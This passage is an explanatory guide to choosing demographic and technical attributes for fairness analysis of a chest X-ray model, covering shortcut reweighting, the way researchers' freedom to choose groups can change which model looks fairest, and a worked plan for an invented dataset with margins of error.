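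Suppose there are 800 training X-rays, 400 from each sex, and that pacemaker and diagnosis match (both present or both absent) in 380 images from one sex and 320 from the other. Balancing by sex changes nothing because the sexes are already equal, so the model still learns from 700 of the 800 images that a pacemaker means disease. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis removes this association by giving the other 100 images as much total weight as the 700. But 80 of those 100 come from one sex, so a smaller imbalance remains. Balancing all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and diagnosis removes that too.

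Alloula and colleagues used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test data. Grouping by sex could not reduce the divergence below 0.527, its value with no correction. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis could reduce it to 0.113, and grouping by all three attributes could reduce it to zero. Groupings that allowed a lower divergence tended to give better models, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value.

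Dividing groups more finely than necessary made no significant difference. Errors in the group labels caused limited harm, and the reweighting methods still performed better than no correction when half of the labels were noisy. So a developer who is unsure which categories matter can probably train with detailed ones, even if some are too small to score separately in testing.

The researchers knew which groups to use because they had put the shortcuts into the data themselves, whereas a developer with a real dataset usually doesn't know. The groups defined by the second attribute were also the same size, so the study provides little evidence about correcting for under-representation. It does give good reason to look for the cause of a performance gap between groups before balancing them.

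### Why one method may not suit every attribute

Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, criticises the many fairness papers that define a method for "attribute A" and add that A could be race or gender, as if the choice made no difference. Wang accepts that the same method often works for both, but argues that researchers should justify each transfer from one attribute to another.

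One of Wang's examples is a test of stereotypes in language models. Its developers took sentences such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and replaced "women" with every other group. The version about Asians is not a familiar stereotype, and may be the opposite of one, so a model's response to it means something different from its response to the original.

Attributes also differ in how many people the usual categories leave out. Classifying Americans as Black or white omits about 11% of them, while classifying them as men or women omits 1% to 2%. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. National figures can be a poor guide to local populations. For example, American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 3% of the US population but 22% of Alaska's.

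Rules that let auditors leave out small groups can hide poor results. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but lets auditors exclude a category with less than 2% of the data. Group C in the example above has exactly 2%, so if a similar rule applied to X-rays, one fewer record in that group would allow the developer to exclude it, even though it has the worst results.

Wang thinks context can also shorten the list of groups. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, she considers gender, race, age and learning ability, and suggests that sexual orientation and marital status may not be especially relevant. Analysing combinations of attributes therefore need not mean analysing endless groups. But a list based on law and history would not have included pacemakers. A developer needs social context to decide which people the model must serve equally well, and technical knowledge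 to find out why it fails to do so.

### Objections to analysing many attributes

A long list of technical attributes could draw attention away from discrimination. In the Boston X-rays, performance depended much more on image view than on race, so a developer might conclude that race is a minor issue. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) warn in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that treating race as just another attribute can play down the structural causes of unfairness. Listing race alongside scanner settings might make this worse.

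Technical attributes can be part of how discrimination works. Ferrante and Echeveste note that image quality depends on the equipment a health centre can afford, so a model that fails on low-resolution images may fail mostly on poorer patients. Developers who analysed only resolution could mistake this inequality for an engineering fault, and if they analysed only race, they would see the gap but not its cause. They should therefore report results for demographic groups even when technical attributes have larger effects.

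A finding of low sensitivity could also become an excuse. Alloula and colleagues found that the share of non-white patients in the training data hardly affected performance, so a company might see no reason to pay to recruit more of them. But the finding covers one task at one hospital and puts all non-white patients together. A company also needs test data from a group to know whether its model works for them, even if training data from other groups would be enough.

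Another argument for representation does not depend on accuracy. Few people would accept a jury system that excluded women, even if someone proved that the verdicts would be the same. Similarly, patients affected by a medical tool have a claim to be invited to take part in the research behind it, and to have their illnesses studied, though they may refuse. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe risks that collecting demographic data can create for individuals and communities.

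Finally, the more ways there are to divide the data, the easier it is to report only those that make a model look good. Simson and colleagues found nine papers that used the same records of a Portuguese bank's telephone sales, in seven different versions. The papers differed in which file they used, which attribute they treated as protected and where they divided people by age. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. The average correlation between versions was 0.75 for rankings by predictive performance, but 0.04 for rankings by fairness, measured by differences in error rates between groups. A researcher could therefore change which model looked fairest by changing the version.

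This shows how much freedom people had in choosing a version, though not that anyone chose dishonestly. Developers can limit that freedom by publishing the attributes, groups and performance measures before they see any results, and then reporting the results for all of them. A fixed list can miss an unexpected problem, so developers should still be free to look beyond it. They should label anything they find that way as exploratory and check it on new data, because a search through many groups will turn up some differences by chance.

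### Choosing attributes for the invented dataset

The developer of the original invented dataset, with its 10,000 X-rays, could proceed as follows.

1. **Describe the use.** The model will help to detect a disease in next year's patients at the three hospitals. This determines the target population and rules out borrowing categories from, say, employment law, where US protection against age discrimination starts at 40.

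2. **List the attributes, with a reason for each.** Sex, age and ethnic group belong on the list because patients are entitled to equally good care, and hospital and period because they may change the image or the label. The developer should add image view and scanner type, which may be available from the image files. Disability could affect how a patient is positioned. If nobody recorded it, the developer should list it as unassessed.

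3. **Define the groups before looking at results.** Groups A, B and C stay separate, as do the five age bands. Period boundaries should follow known events, such as the arrival of a new scanner, and not simply produce equal counts. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a framework called CIRCSheets for documenting how and why developers chose racial categories.

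4. **Work out what the data can measure.** Suppose that 10% of patients in each group are ill and the model detects 80% of them. The developer can test every record by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The approximate margins of error for the smallest group on each attribute would then be as follows.

| Attribute | Smallest group | Records | Ill patients | Margin of error (points) |
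|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 4,800 | 480 | ±4 |
| Ethnic group | C | 500 | 50 | ±11 |
| Age | 80 and over | 300 | 30 | ±14 |
| Hospital | Hospital 3 | 500 | 50 | ±11 |
| Period | First | 1,000 | 100 | ±8 |

5. **Decide what to collect.** A margin of ±10 points needs about 62 ill patients, or 620 records. The developer would need about 120 more records from group C, 120 more from hospital 3 and 320 more from people aged 80 or over. Matching the target population would take many more from group C, and the patients' claim to be represented is a reason to try, even if a test shows that the model's performance barely depends on their share.

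6. **Count more combinations than are scored.** The developer can count the records for all 113 pairs of values, but should give a separate detection rate only where there are enough ill patients. With 12 records, group C at hospital 2 would have about one. The report should give the count and state that the model's performance for these patients is unknown.

7. **Look for the cause before correcting a gap.** Suppose the model misses more disease in group C than in group A. The developer should first compare the two groups on X-rays from the same hospital and type of scanner. If the gap disappears, balancing by ethnic group may do nothing, and the developer should try balancing by scanner and diagnosis instead, then measure the result for group C again.
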